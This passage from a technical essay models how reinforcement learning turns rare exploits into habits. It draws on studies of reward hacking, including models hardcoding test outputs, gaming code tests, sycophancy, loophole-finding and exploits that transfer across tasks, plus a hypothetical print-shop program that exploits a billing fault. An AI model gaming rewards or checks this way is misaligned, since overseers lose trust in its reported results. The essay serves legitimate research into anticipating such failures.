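Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a rare behaviour has to succeed before it becomes common. In their text game, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. The default tool, the key in this example, normally works 80 per cent of the time. In one game in twenty, the lock has changed and only the hammer works. Every failure produces the same message, so a player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

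An ideal player starts with a 5 per cent belief that the lock has changed. One failure raises this to 21 per cent, a second to 57 and a third to 87. Switching to the hammer is better once the belief exceeds about 44 per cent, so the player should try the key twice and then switch. Although using the hammer is the intended solution, it presents a learner with the same difficulty as an exploit, because the better action is rare and the familiar one usually works.

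The researchers trained small language models from scratch, each on 9 million games by scripted players, which let them set exactly how often the models saw a timely switch. The rate ranged from one in 23 decisions after two failures down to one in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO, normally for 200 updates of 512 attempts each, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit.

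When the models had seen plenty of timely switching, GRPO moved them towards the best decision after both one and two failures. The probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22 to 10 per cent after one failure and rose from 56 to 77 per cent after two.

When switching was rarer, runs mostly learned to switch on all of the game's test rules or on none. There were nine of these rules, each pairing an obstacle with a default tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of them, 53 learned all nine and 19 ended in between. A run took off if the model learned to switch on more than half of the rules. At the highest switching frequency (one in 23), 21 of 30 runs took off, while none of the 90 runs at one in 232 or lower did. Between those frequencies, runs from the same starting model might take off with one group size and not with another.

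### Counting successful groups

One number, which the researchers could calculate before training, predicted the odds well. A successful group is one in which at least one attempt switches to the hammer and wins. If pᵢ is the starting model's hit rate on problem i, and training shows each problem r times in groups of G, the expected number of successful groups is

D = Σᵢ r · [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴳ]

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted the chance of take-off to 400 runs:

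P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 · log₁₀ D))

About 10 expected groups give a 10 per cent chance, 35 give even odds, and 80 give 90 per cent. The growth equation helps explain why such a count should work. The climb takes about 1/(ηΔp₀) attempts, and a program that stayed at its starting hit rate would collect 1/(ηΔ) successes in that time, whatever p₀ was. A rarer behaviour therefore needs a longer run but the same expected number of successes at the starting rate, which is about 35 in this game.

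Suppose the print shop's program has a hit rate of one in 10,000 and trains in groups of 16. If the same threshold applied, even odds would require about 22,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts. That is 35 times the expected wait for the first double count.

The count explains a surprising effect of group size. All the runs in this table started from models that had seen the most frequent switch:

| Group size | Groups | Total attempts | Expected groups with a changed lock | Runs that took off |
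|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 102,400 | 1,280 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 102,400 | 320 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 102,400 | 80 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 102,400 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 409,600 | 80 | 6 of 10 |
| 256 | 3,200 (400 problems, eight times each) | 819,200 | 160 | 10 of 10 |

The hammer can win only where the lock has changed, and with groups of 256 attempts, the standard budget covers about 20 such locks. That limits a run to about 20 successful groups, meaning groups with at least one win. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues argue that a second win in a group adds little because the first already points the group's update towards the hammer. That can't be the whole explanation, because their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards, so a second win nearly doubles the average gradient from a group of 256. Still, in every setting they tried,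 the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of winning attempts.

Large groups can still help learning. Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of samples per problem and found that groups of 64 mostly gave the best accuracy, with the best size rising to 128 for larger budgets. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that with 7-billion-parameter models, small groups were preferable when compute was scarce and large ones when it was plentiful. Both studies measured overall accuracy on mathematics, where a steadier estimate of the gradient is valuable. Visiting many situations where a rare behaviour could be rewarded can matter more for discovering it.

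The most important test for the argument about exploits used the switch that no run had learned, which was shown in one of 232 decisions. The researchers gave ten runs four times the original budget and ten runs eight times. The count predicted that 15.1 of the 20 runs would take off, and 15 did. By the same count, a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of taking off with a switch ten times rarer. An exploit that never appears in a small pilot may therefore become a habit in a longer run of the same training.

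Restarting is a poor use of a fixed amount of training because each restart discards progress. Of ten starting models, the number that took off at least once fell from 9 with one restart to 7 with two, 5 with four and 3 with eight. Repeating problems helps more than the count predicts, because the hit rate on a problem rises with practice and the count uses only the starting rate. With the number of groups held constant, showing each problem 1, 4, 8, 32 or 64 times gave 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 take-offs out of ten, while the prediction stayed at about 6. The same applies to a print shop that repeatedly trains its program on the same few days of orders.

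### How ordinary success suppresses a rare behaviour

In the two-action model, an exploit that earns more reward never becomes less likely on average, but in the key-and-hammer runs it sometimes did. Where the switch was too rare for take-off, training cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half. The model kept earning reward with the key, so training kept reinforcing its use.

A third action is enough to produce this effect. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with a best, a middling and a worst action. With starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, it moved towards the middling action first and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. In the print shop, running the shortest job could be the middling action, since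 it is better than running the oldest. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a case in which the best action's score falls throughout the first stage of training.

Shared parameters add to the problem. *Ray Interference* works it out for a policy that faces two situations, each with its own correct action, and uses one parameter in both. If p is the success rate in the first situation and c the success rate in the second, then

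dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² − p(1 − p) · c(1 − c)

where the learning rate is 1. The first term is the growth equation again, and the second is the loss caused by learning the other task. At p = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the loss is about 13 times the gain. The loss fades as c approaches 1, but by then p may be so small that growth has almost stopped.

For small p, this has the form dp/dt ≈ ηΔp² − sp, where s is the rate of suppression. Growth is proportional to p² and suppression to p, so the behaviour becomes more likely only if p is above s/(ηΔ). The probability of the eight-step exploit in the earlier example halved every 1,000 attempts, so s is about 0.0007. With ηΔ = 0.1, the break-even point is 0.007. While suppression continues at that rate, an exploit with a starting probability of one in 81 will tend to become more likely, and one that starts at one in 6,561 will tend to fade.

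Such a break-even point would also explain why most runs learned everything or nothing. Near that point, a few early successes can decide the outcome. Rad and colleagues compare this sampling luck to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues seem to have observed runs on both sides of the break-even point. When each problem came up eight times, the chance of a winning switch on fresh problems had grown 2.5-fold after 100 updates, but without repeats it had fallen to 0.7 of its starting value.

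Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied an extreme case in which training suppresses an action before the agent reaches the only place it is useful. An agent walking along a corridor learns that "descend" does nothing there. Because the network represents the corridor and the staircase in similar ways, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent has seen it. They proved that this probability declines exponentially for policies whose scores are linear in shared features, and experiments in three game environments confirmed the decline. Resubmitting a job is similar if it ordinarily wastes time and helps only after an unusual history. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, limits how far the probability falls but slows learning somewhat.

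The damage may be reversible. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued 30 training runs that had failed to take off, 21 then took off, compared with 9 of 10 fresh runs given the same additional training. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. But *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves that as a behaviour's probability approaches zero, so do its chance of appearing in a group and its expected gradient. Each further drop in probability therefore makes recovery slower. Replaying old successes avoids this because the policy does not have to rediscover them.

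Ordinary success is an even stronger obstacle to learning an exploit when the exploit earns no more reward than doing the task as intended. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if two outcomes earn equal reward, the more likely one gets the larger update, which widens the gap between them. A model that already writes correct code is therefore unlikely to drift towards printing the expected test outputs if both get full marks. When the model is weak, the same feedback can favour a shortcut. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a task in which a poor starting model learns reasoning that only sometimes reaches the right answer, because the correct reasoning gives it no clear advantage at any single step.

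### The rule on which the hammer was never tried

In one of the runs where switching increased sharply, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules during GRPO training. Its probability of switching to that tool for that rule still rose by 93 percentage points.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction of the sampling condition by saying that training had reinforced a more general skill, trying the other tool after the default fails. The model had used that skill successfully on other rules. All nine test rules and 30 further rules in the original games shared this pattern, so a success on any test rule could strengthen the same skill. Whether the run took off predicted whether a particular decision improved, but how often the model tried the hammer at that decision barely did. The researchers have not looked inside the models to confirm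 the explanation, but it is consistent with the formula for shared parameters when K is positive.

An estimate of an exploit's hit rate, p, should therefore cover the whole family of behaviours that training would reinforce together. Suppose the billing fault affects posters, leaflets and business cards, and the program very rarely resubmits each kind of job. If the network treats them alike, successes on all three count towards the same threshold, and the habit can spread to a fourth product that the program has never resubmitted.

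### From small models to large ones

The main experiments used models with 10.7 million parameters, and the researchers repeated some of the experiments with models of 1.3 million and 85 million. Model size had no detectable effect on the number of successful groups a run needed. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser raised that number two- to threefold. Dividing rewards by their spread, or adding a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, raised it by a factor of about 1.5. Counting groups was the best predictor in all 13 settings, which covered 910 runs.

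Even so, these results don't justify applying the figure of 35 to a commercial language model. When the researchers left one model size out of the fit, they could not predict its results from the others, so there is no support for extrapolating to models a thousand times larger. The game is also unusually uniform, with a vocabulary of 108 tokens and dozens of rules that share the same structure. This probably makes all-or-nothing learning more likely than it would be for a mixed set of tasks.

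Larger models also show a long plateau followed by a sudden rise. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports this pattern for a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of programming problem and for a 14-billion-parameter model on one. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar curve for tasks of increasing length, where reward stays near zero until the policy can reliably carry out the longer ones. These results fit the growth equation, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve, and neither paper tests the count of successful groups.

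*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the starting hit rate matters. It applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of a language model's pretraining. Checkpoints that could solve more problems within a given number of tries before reinforcement learning could generally solve more afterward.

However, a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model will not learn something. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems that a model had failed on all eight initial attempts. During training that did not use the correct answers, the model eventually solved about 65 per cent of them. It may have solved some by applying skills it learned on other problems. Others don't need that explanation, because a model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about two-thirds of the time.

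Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. As they expected, on single decisions it switched less readily on rules where its prior belief in the default tool was stronger. But the final version won only 60 per cent of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so they could not train it on the game or count its successful groups.

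## Partial rewards and easier tasks that lead to an exploit

The waiting times so far apply to exploits that give no reward until the last step. If an exploit gives some reward earlier, the number of steps matters much less.

Give the print-shop program ten actions instead of three (A = 10), and suppose that the billing fault requires five particular actions in a row (k = 5). If only the complete sequence pays, a program that chooses at random needs 10⁵, or 100,000, tries on average. Now suppose that each correct action earns a bonus of its own. The program finds the first action after about ten tries and learns to take it. It then needs about ten more tries to find the second, and so on, which makes about 50 in all. With qᵢ as the probability of taking step i, the expected number of tries is

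1/q₁ × 1/q₂ × … × 1/qₖ if only the last step pays

1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/qₖ if every step pays

Many cases fall in between:

| Steps that pay | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| Fifth only | 100,000 |
| First and fifth | 10,010 |
| Third and fifth | 1,100 |
| Second, fourth and fifth | 210 |
| All five | 50 |

An agent spends most of its search time on the longest run of actions without a reward. If an exploit takes five actions, a bonus for the third means the agent never has to find more than three in a row by luck, compared with four if the bonus is for the first.

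These figures cover only first discoveries. If each search had to succeed 35 times, roughly the number of successful groups that gave even odds in the key-and-hammer game, the two extremes would rise to 1,750 and 3.5 million tries, with the same ratio between them.

The bonus also has to be larger than the reward the program gives up to get it. If each step means the shop finishes one fewer job, and the bonus is only a fifth of the reward for a job, the program learns to avoid the first step, just as an agent in Deep Sea learns not to move right because of the small penalties. The program also needs some way to tell how far along the sequence it is, or it can't learn a different action for each step.

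People often give partial credit so that the intended task is easier to learn. Partial credit can also unintentionally reward other things, including progress towards an outside exploit.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a case of this in electronic hardware. Layzell wanted a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. He plugged ten transistors into a board of electronic switches, which a computer could set to wire the transistors together in any combination. A genetic algorithm searched for good switch settings by building each candidate circuit on the board, measuring its output, and breeding new candidates from those that ranked highest, always keeping the best one. The algorithm had no description of the transistors or the laboratory.

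At first Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search never got going, because a random tangle of transistors almost never oscillates. He therefore began to reward the strength of any output, even noise. The score became

a + c · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_target the desired 25 kilohertz and c a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards steadiness. If the frequency was 60 hertz or less, the circuit scored only a. Layzell set this limit so that a circuit could not pass off the 50-hertz hum of the British mains supply as oscillation.

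Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Their signals were steady enough to score well because each measurement lasted only two milliseconds.

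A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. Metal tracks on the board that led to an open switch gave the circuits both. When a person's hand came close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose, which confirmed to the researchers that the input drew almost no current.

Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some stopped working when the researchers unplugged the oscilloscope, because current had been flowing to ground through it. Some stopped oscillating when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again, whether the iron was on or off, only after the computer reset the switches in the original order.

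The radio circuits show that trial and error can exploit an outside signal that nothing in the system represents. Layzell had even blocked the outside signal he expected.

The score was graded, so the radio circuits do not show that trial and error can make a long unrewarded leap. A circuit that picked up a faint signal scored slightly more than a silent one, and a circuit that amplified the signal better scored higher still. Once the signal was strong enough for the frequency meter, at about 10 millivolts, steadiness and closeness to 25 kilohertz also counted. This route is an inference from the formula, since Bird and Layzell do not trace the sequence of designs. The reward for noise got the search for oscillators started, but it also rewarded the first steps towards a radio.

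Evolution also had two advantages over reinforcement learning. It scored each circuit as a whole, so there was no need to determine which of many actions had led to the reward. It also kept the best circuit intact, so a lucky discovery could not be lost, whereas REINFORCE makes a lucky action only slightly more likely. The radio signal was available at almost any moment and affected the score within milliseconds, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploits with delayed effects.

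Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer would have had to decide in advance which signals could reach the circuit. By the same reasoning, a print-shop program that trains in a simulator without a billing system cannot discover the double count during training.

### When every attempt fails

Layzell got his search started by changing the score. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that changing the mix of tasks in language-model training can work where more elaborate scoring fails. Their task gives the model a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model has to write out the path from the centre to a named tip, and earns a reward only if the whole path is right. The starting model, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters,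 never got it right.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods, and all of them ended with no successes:

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, got no signal because every attempt scored zero.
- VinePPO scores each step of the reasoning by restarting from just before and just after it and comparing how often the restarts succeed. Every restart failed, so every step scored zero too.
- Progress Rewards does the same with restarts by a second model, called the prover. The researchers used provers that could solve 65 or 85 per cent of these graphs, so at least half of the steps received some signal. The learner still failed, and its answers often broke down into repeated characters. The researchers think that the provers were too unlike the learner for their signal to be useful.
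- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning encourages variety by rewarding a set of attempts for containing at least one success. It was unstable with one setting and learned nothing with another.

The methods themselves worked, since all four succeeded on a graph with three branches of three nodes, which the starting model solved about 20 per cent of the time.

The model learned to solve the large graph when the researchers added an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes and trained it with plain Dr. GRPO. Adding graphs easier than these did not help. When the added graphs had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then guess. When their branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. Mixing all the sizes together also worked, so the researchers did not need to know in advance which size would help.

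A model trained only on the five-branch graphs solved about 65 per cent of the ten-branch graphs, though it had never earned a reward on one. So if a model never finds an exploit before training, that is weak evidence that it won't find the exploit after training on a related task.

Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the easier graphs teach skills, such as following a branch to its end and coming back, and that the model then searches over skills instead of single tokens. The print shop's program could find its exploit in the same way. Suppose it learns a five-action routine for reprinting spoiled posters, which is part of its proper job. If running that routine on a finished job triggers the billing fault, the exploit takes one choice instead of five. A program that treats the routine as one option among ten will find the double count after about ten tries instead of 100,000.

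The experiment used one small model on one kind of puzzle, and the researchers leave open whether the result carries over to mathematics or programming.

### Partial credit as a warm-up

*RL Grokking Recipe* got past zero reward in a programming task by changing how programs were scored. In the task, a model writes programs in an invented language to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 tries at each problem, and training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress.

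The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests that its program passed. This reward rose for about 100 training steps and levelled off, but the model still produced almost no complete solutions. From that point they went back to the pass-or-fail reward. The model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the problems for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

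The partial credit raised the hit rate from practically zero to a level high enough for training on the pass-or-fail reward to improve it, but did not itself teach the model to solve the puzzles. Each training step normally included 768 attempts, so 450 steps contain about 346,000. Even a hit rate of one in 1,000 would supply about 350 successes. A partial reward can therefore matter long after it has been removed, and someone who checks only the final version of a scoring rule may miss how an exploit became reachable.

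Partial credit does not always lead a model to a full solution. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never solved any of the problems.

Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if they exercised a skill that the target puzzles needed. The researchers first trained a model on basic puzzles, and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. One family involved recognising patterns in the tape, as the target family did, and training on it led to near-complete mastery of the target. Training on the other, which involved treating the colours as binary numbers, led to no progress on the target. To judge whether ordinary training brings an exploit closer, one would have to ask which parts of the exploit the ordinary tasks exercise, because their difficulty is a poor guide.

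In a separate experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a model to write simulations of bouncing objects, with each problem using one complication, such as a moving container or gravity. The model then solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two of these complications, although it had never trained on a combination and had solved almost none before training. But it still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of motion. After ordinary training, a model may therefore be able to find an exploit that combines familiar parts, but may not find one that needs a new idea.

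### Partial rewards that lead elsewhere

Partial rewards can also stop a learner from looking further. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a set of small grid puzzles for language models. In some of these puzzles, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score for the behaviour the designers wanted. In the boat race, for example, the agent earns reward by stepping onto arrow tiles that mark a circuit. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the puzzle, ended up repeatedly stepping on and off the same tile.

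The researchers then trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on several of the puzzles. Training increased the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score. They attributed this to the models' early competence, which let them quickly find a strategy that earned a little reward and settle on it before discovering the safer one. Finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration and an entropy bonus did not solve the problem.

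Here the early reward led towards an exploit and away from the intended behaviour, but an early reward could also lead away from a larger exploit. A print-shop program that earns a steady bonus from the first two steps of a billing fault may never complete the other three if trying them means giving up the bonus. The table of expected tries assumes that the program keeps exploring after each reward.

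### From small exploits to larger ones

An easy exploit can also serve the same purpose as the five-branch graph by preparing a model for a harder exploit that training never rewarded. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, a 2024 report, describes three ways a model might come to exploit a task. It might copy a human example, find the exploit by accident, or apply what it learned from exploiting other tasks. The first two are less likely for sophisticated and dangerous exploits, which makes the third more important.

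The researchers tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of questions whose flawed scoring rewarded behaviour such as agreeing with the user's beliefs. In each of 15 rounds, the model answered every question five times and then trained on its highest-scoring answers. On four other sets with more serious exploits, the rate of exploitation rose 2.6-fold on average, with increases ranging from 1 to 19 percentage points. The model also reasoned more often about how somebody would evaluate its answer, which is useful on many tasks with flawed scoring. However, all the questions were multiple choice, and the exploits took little skill.

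According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) and two later papers showed that rewarding some exploits can lead to more harmful behaviour. The 2026 study compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited flawed tasks more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled on coding tasks but rose by only 43 per cent on others, perhaps because much of the training was on code. Some of the increase may come from greater skill, since before this training the models often could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

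Experiments that train on one exploit and test on another isolate the effect better. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to game code tests, and the model's rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent although the training had not rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent, which reduces the expected number of attempts needed to produce a first instance of code gaming from about 24 to fewer than four. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), exploits that models learned on number puzzles carried over to an ordinary programming test.

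Training on other tasks can even work better than training on the target task. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained a model to find loopholes in realistic regulations. At its best point in training, the model found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in two unfamiliar sets of artificial regulations than models trained on those sets.

The seriousness of an exploit does not seem to be much of a barrier either. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained GPT-4.1 on examples of exploits that cause minor harm. The model's success rate at exploits that require serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 per cent. The training was supervised, so the model did not have to discover the first exploits itself. The tasks also all had a similar structure.

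Shared parameters may explain this, as they may explain how a model learned the rule in the key-and-hammer game without trying the hammer. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of taking a shortcut was almost the same before and after reinforcement learning with access to an exploit. So training may make more use of a concept the model already has, rather than build a new one for each exploit.

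How much training on some exploits transfers to others depends heavily on the model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI trained four models on examples of 13 types of coding exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 per cent. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 per cent. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models learned to exploit so slowly in its reinforcement learning experiments because they rarely try exploits without being asked.

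Transfer can vary across tasks even for a single model. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS 20B with reinforcement learning in coding environments that it could exploit. Its exploitation rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent on one unfamiliar set of coding tasks, but only slightly on another and on a set of mostly unrelated single-answer tasks.

In many of these tests, the model could tell from the prompt how it would be scored. The serious-harm tasks stated the scoring outright, and EleutherAI put hints in its problem descriptions. A habit of looking for flaws in the scoring is useful there, but it would not reveal the billing system to the print-shop program, which can neither see nor infer it. Transfer to an exploit that depends on something the agent does not model would have to come from actions similar to ones training has already rewarded, such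 as resubmitting other kinds of job.

### The order of the tasks

If learning one exploit makes others more likely, the order in which a model trains on its tasks should affect when exploitation takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in 325 training runs on programming problems that a model could either solve or exploit. Its simulator tracks the probabilities of correct, exploitative and other answers for each problem, and estimates how much rewarding an exploit on one problem raises exploitation on the rest. After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted when at least half of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts would be exploitative, with a typical error of 11.3 per cent.

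In one set of problems, the model could pass by satisfying only the example tests in the prompt. At first it did this mostly with programs that gave wrong answers in other cases, and only rarely by writing the expected outputs into the code, but writing in the outputs eventually became the dominant behaviour. A higher starting rate of exploitation did not always make exploitation dominate sooner, so an estimate based only on starting rates would be misleading here.

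Starting with easy problems made the takeover happen earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct solutions are rare and compete little with exploits. The kind of curriculum that can help a model learn a difficult task may therefore also help it learn an exploit. Four orders that the researchers designed and then selected with the simulator delayed the takeover by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four standard orders of the same problems, and the models solved slightly more problems without exploits before it happened.

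## Crediting a delayed or noisy reward within an attempt

Suppose the print-shop program triggers the double count fairly often, and the extra reward Δ arrives before the attempt ends. The program still learns the exploit only if training makes resubmitting more likely on balance. That depends on how the learning rule carries reward back over the d steps between resubmitting and receiving Δ, and on how much other variation, σ, hides Δ.

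### Three ways to carry reward back

REINFORCE and GRPO use whole-attempt returns, so a single attempt carries Δ back over any number of steps.

Many learners also discount, multiplying a reward d steps away by γᵈ. With γ = 0.99 and d = 500, the factor is about 0.007, so the reward for an extra job adds less than a hundredth of its value to the return from resubmitting. If resubmitting delays other work enough to lose that much return, a discounting learner is right to avoid it. The usual GRPO formula has no discount, so a reward at the end of an attempt counts in full for the first action.

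Q-learning uses one-step updates, so if the learner goes through a recorded attempt in order, the effect of Δ moves back one step per pass. Each update moves an estimate only a fraction η of the way to its new value, so Δ needs about d/η passes to reach the resubmissions, or 5,000 passes for d = 500 and η = 0.1. A learner such as DQN stores its experience and replays it, so the program does not have to repeat the exploit 5,000 times.

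One-step updates have a more serious problem when the agent cannot see the pending effects of its actions. Suppose the screen looks the same after four resubmissions as after none. The estimate for that screen is then an average over both cases, so the last resubmission leads to a situation with the same estimated value as any other action would. More passes do not help, because the double count raises the estimate for the screen and therefore for all the actions that lead there. A network that remembers its recent actions can avoid this problem because it can distinguish the two cases.

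Mixtures combine the two approaches. The best known is generalized advantage estimation, which PPO uses:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(s) is the estimated future reward from situation s, and δₜ measures how much better a step went than expected. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step rule, and setting it to 1 gives the whole-attempt return minus a baseline. For values in between, the δ from d steps later has weight (γλ)ᵈ.

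The table gives the share of Δ that reaches the last resubmission directly. The last two rows assume that the value estimates do not depend on whether the program has resubmitted anything.

| Learning rule | d = 20 | d = 100 | d = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-attempt return, no discount | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole-attempt return, γ = 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.95, no discount | 0.36 | 0.006 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
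| One-step update | 0 | 0 | 0 |

How much protection a delay provides therefore depends on the training algorithm. A 500-step delay prevents a one-step learner without memory from learning to exploit a billing fault, but the delay alone does not prevent an agent trained with GRPO from learning to do so.

### Memory and credit assignment

A one-step learner needs memory to credit a hidden effect. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested whether better memory is enough to solve the credit assignment problem. They define a task's credit assignment length as the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives. Its memory length is how far back an agent has to look to predict the next reward and observation. A reward that arrives n steps late gives a task a memory length of n, and may also make credit assignment hard.

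They separated the two with a pair of mazes. In both, an agent walks down a corridor and chooses between two exits at the end, only one of which leads to the goal. In the passive maze, the agent sees at the start which exit is right and has to remember it. In the active maze, this is shown one step behind the starting point, so the agent has to begin by walking the wrong way. Both mazes penalise the agent for falling behind schedule in the corridor, which makes the far end easy to find. The first step in the active maze doesn't affect reward until the end.

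Agents built on Transformers, the network design behind most language models, solved passive mazes that required remembering something for 1,500 steps, while agents built on LSTMs, an older design, began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at a length of 250, although they still reached the end of the corridor. Transformers did better than LSTMs at lengths around 100, and extra layers helped there but not on longer mazes. Results were similar in a game where the agent must pick up a key, spend a long time collecting apples for small rewards, and then use the key on a door.

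These agents all learned from value estimates that they updated step by step, so the experiments show a weakness of that kind of learning and provide little evidence about GRPO. The networks were also small. For a step-by-step learner, though, the print shop resembles the active maze. The program has to remember that it resubmitted the jobs, and training has to credit that action for the later reward. Training may fail to do this even when the network can remember the action.

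### How much noise hides an exploit

Whole-attempt returns carry Δ back over any delay, but they carry all the other variation in reward with it. Suppose that, apart from the exploit, the reward for an attempt varies with standard deviation σ. The average reward over m exploit attempts then has a standard error of σ/√m. Ordinary attempts are much more common, so their average is far more precise and adds little uncertainty. The exploit stands out by z standard errors when

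Δ = zσ/√m, so m = z²σ²/Δ²

Only a fraction p of attempts contain the exploit, so the total number of attempts is

n = z²σ²/(pΔ²)

If Δ = 1, σ = 10, p = 0.01 and z = 2, the learner needs 400 exploit attempts, which takes about 40,000 attempts in all. The first exploit attempt comes after only 100 attempts on average. In the key-and-hammer game, the learner needed about 35 successful groups for even odds, but each attempt there either won or lost.

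The same formula applies to REINFORCE, even though REINFORCE does not carry out a statistical test. In the two-action model, one adjustable score determines the exploit's probability p. While p is small, n attempts raise that score by about nηΔp on average, and noise moves it up or down by about ησ√(np). The ratio of the average rise to the noise is √(np)Δ/σ, and setting this equal to z gives the formula above.

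The threshold is gradual. If p stays nearly constant, the score has about a 98 per cent chance of having moved in the right direction after 40,000 attempts, 84 per cent after 10,000 and 69 per cent after 2,500. Some runs will therefore learn the exploit early through luck. A chance rise in p also leads to more exploit attempts, which speeds up learning, and a chance fall leads to fewer.

Noise also limits how fast the program can safely learn. A rare behaviour takes about 1/(ηΔp) attempts to become a habit. That number meets the noise requirement only if the step size η is at most Δ/(z²σ²), which is 0.0025 in this example. With a larger step size, the random movement can outweigh the average rise before the exploit becomes a habit.

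The σ in the formula is only the variation that the baseline doesn't remove. Suppose 99 per cent of the variance in the shop's reward comes from differences between busy and quiet days. If training compares several attempts at the same day's orders, as GRPO does, σ falls from 10 to 1 and the number of attempts required falls from 40,000 to 400. Developers use better baselines to speed up ordinary learning, but these baselines also make small exploits easier to learn.

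A longer delay usually adds noise, because more unrelated events affect the reward in the meantime. If each step adds independent variation of the same size, σ² grows in proportion to the number of steps. Four times as many steps then require four times as many attempts, or 160,000 in the example.

Discounting increases the number of attempts needed far more. Suppose the original σ of 10 builds up evenly over a delay of 500 steps. A discount of γ = 0.99 reduces the variance to about a tenth, because later variation counts for less, but it reduces Δ² to about one part in 23,000. The number of attempts needed therefore rises about 2,300-fold, to 93 million.

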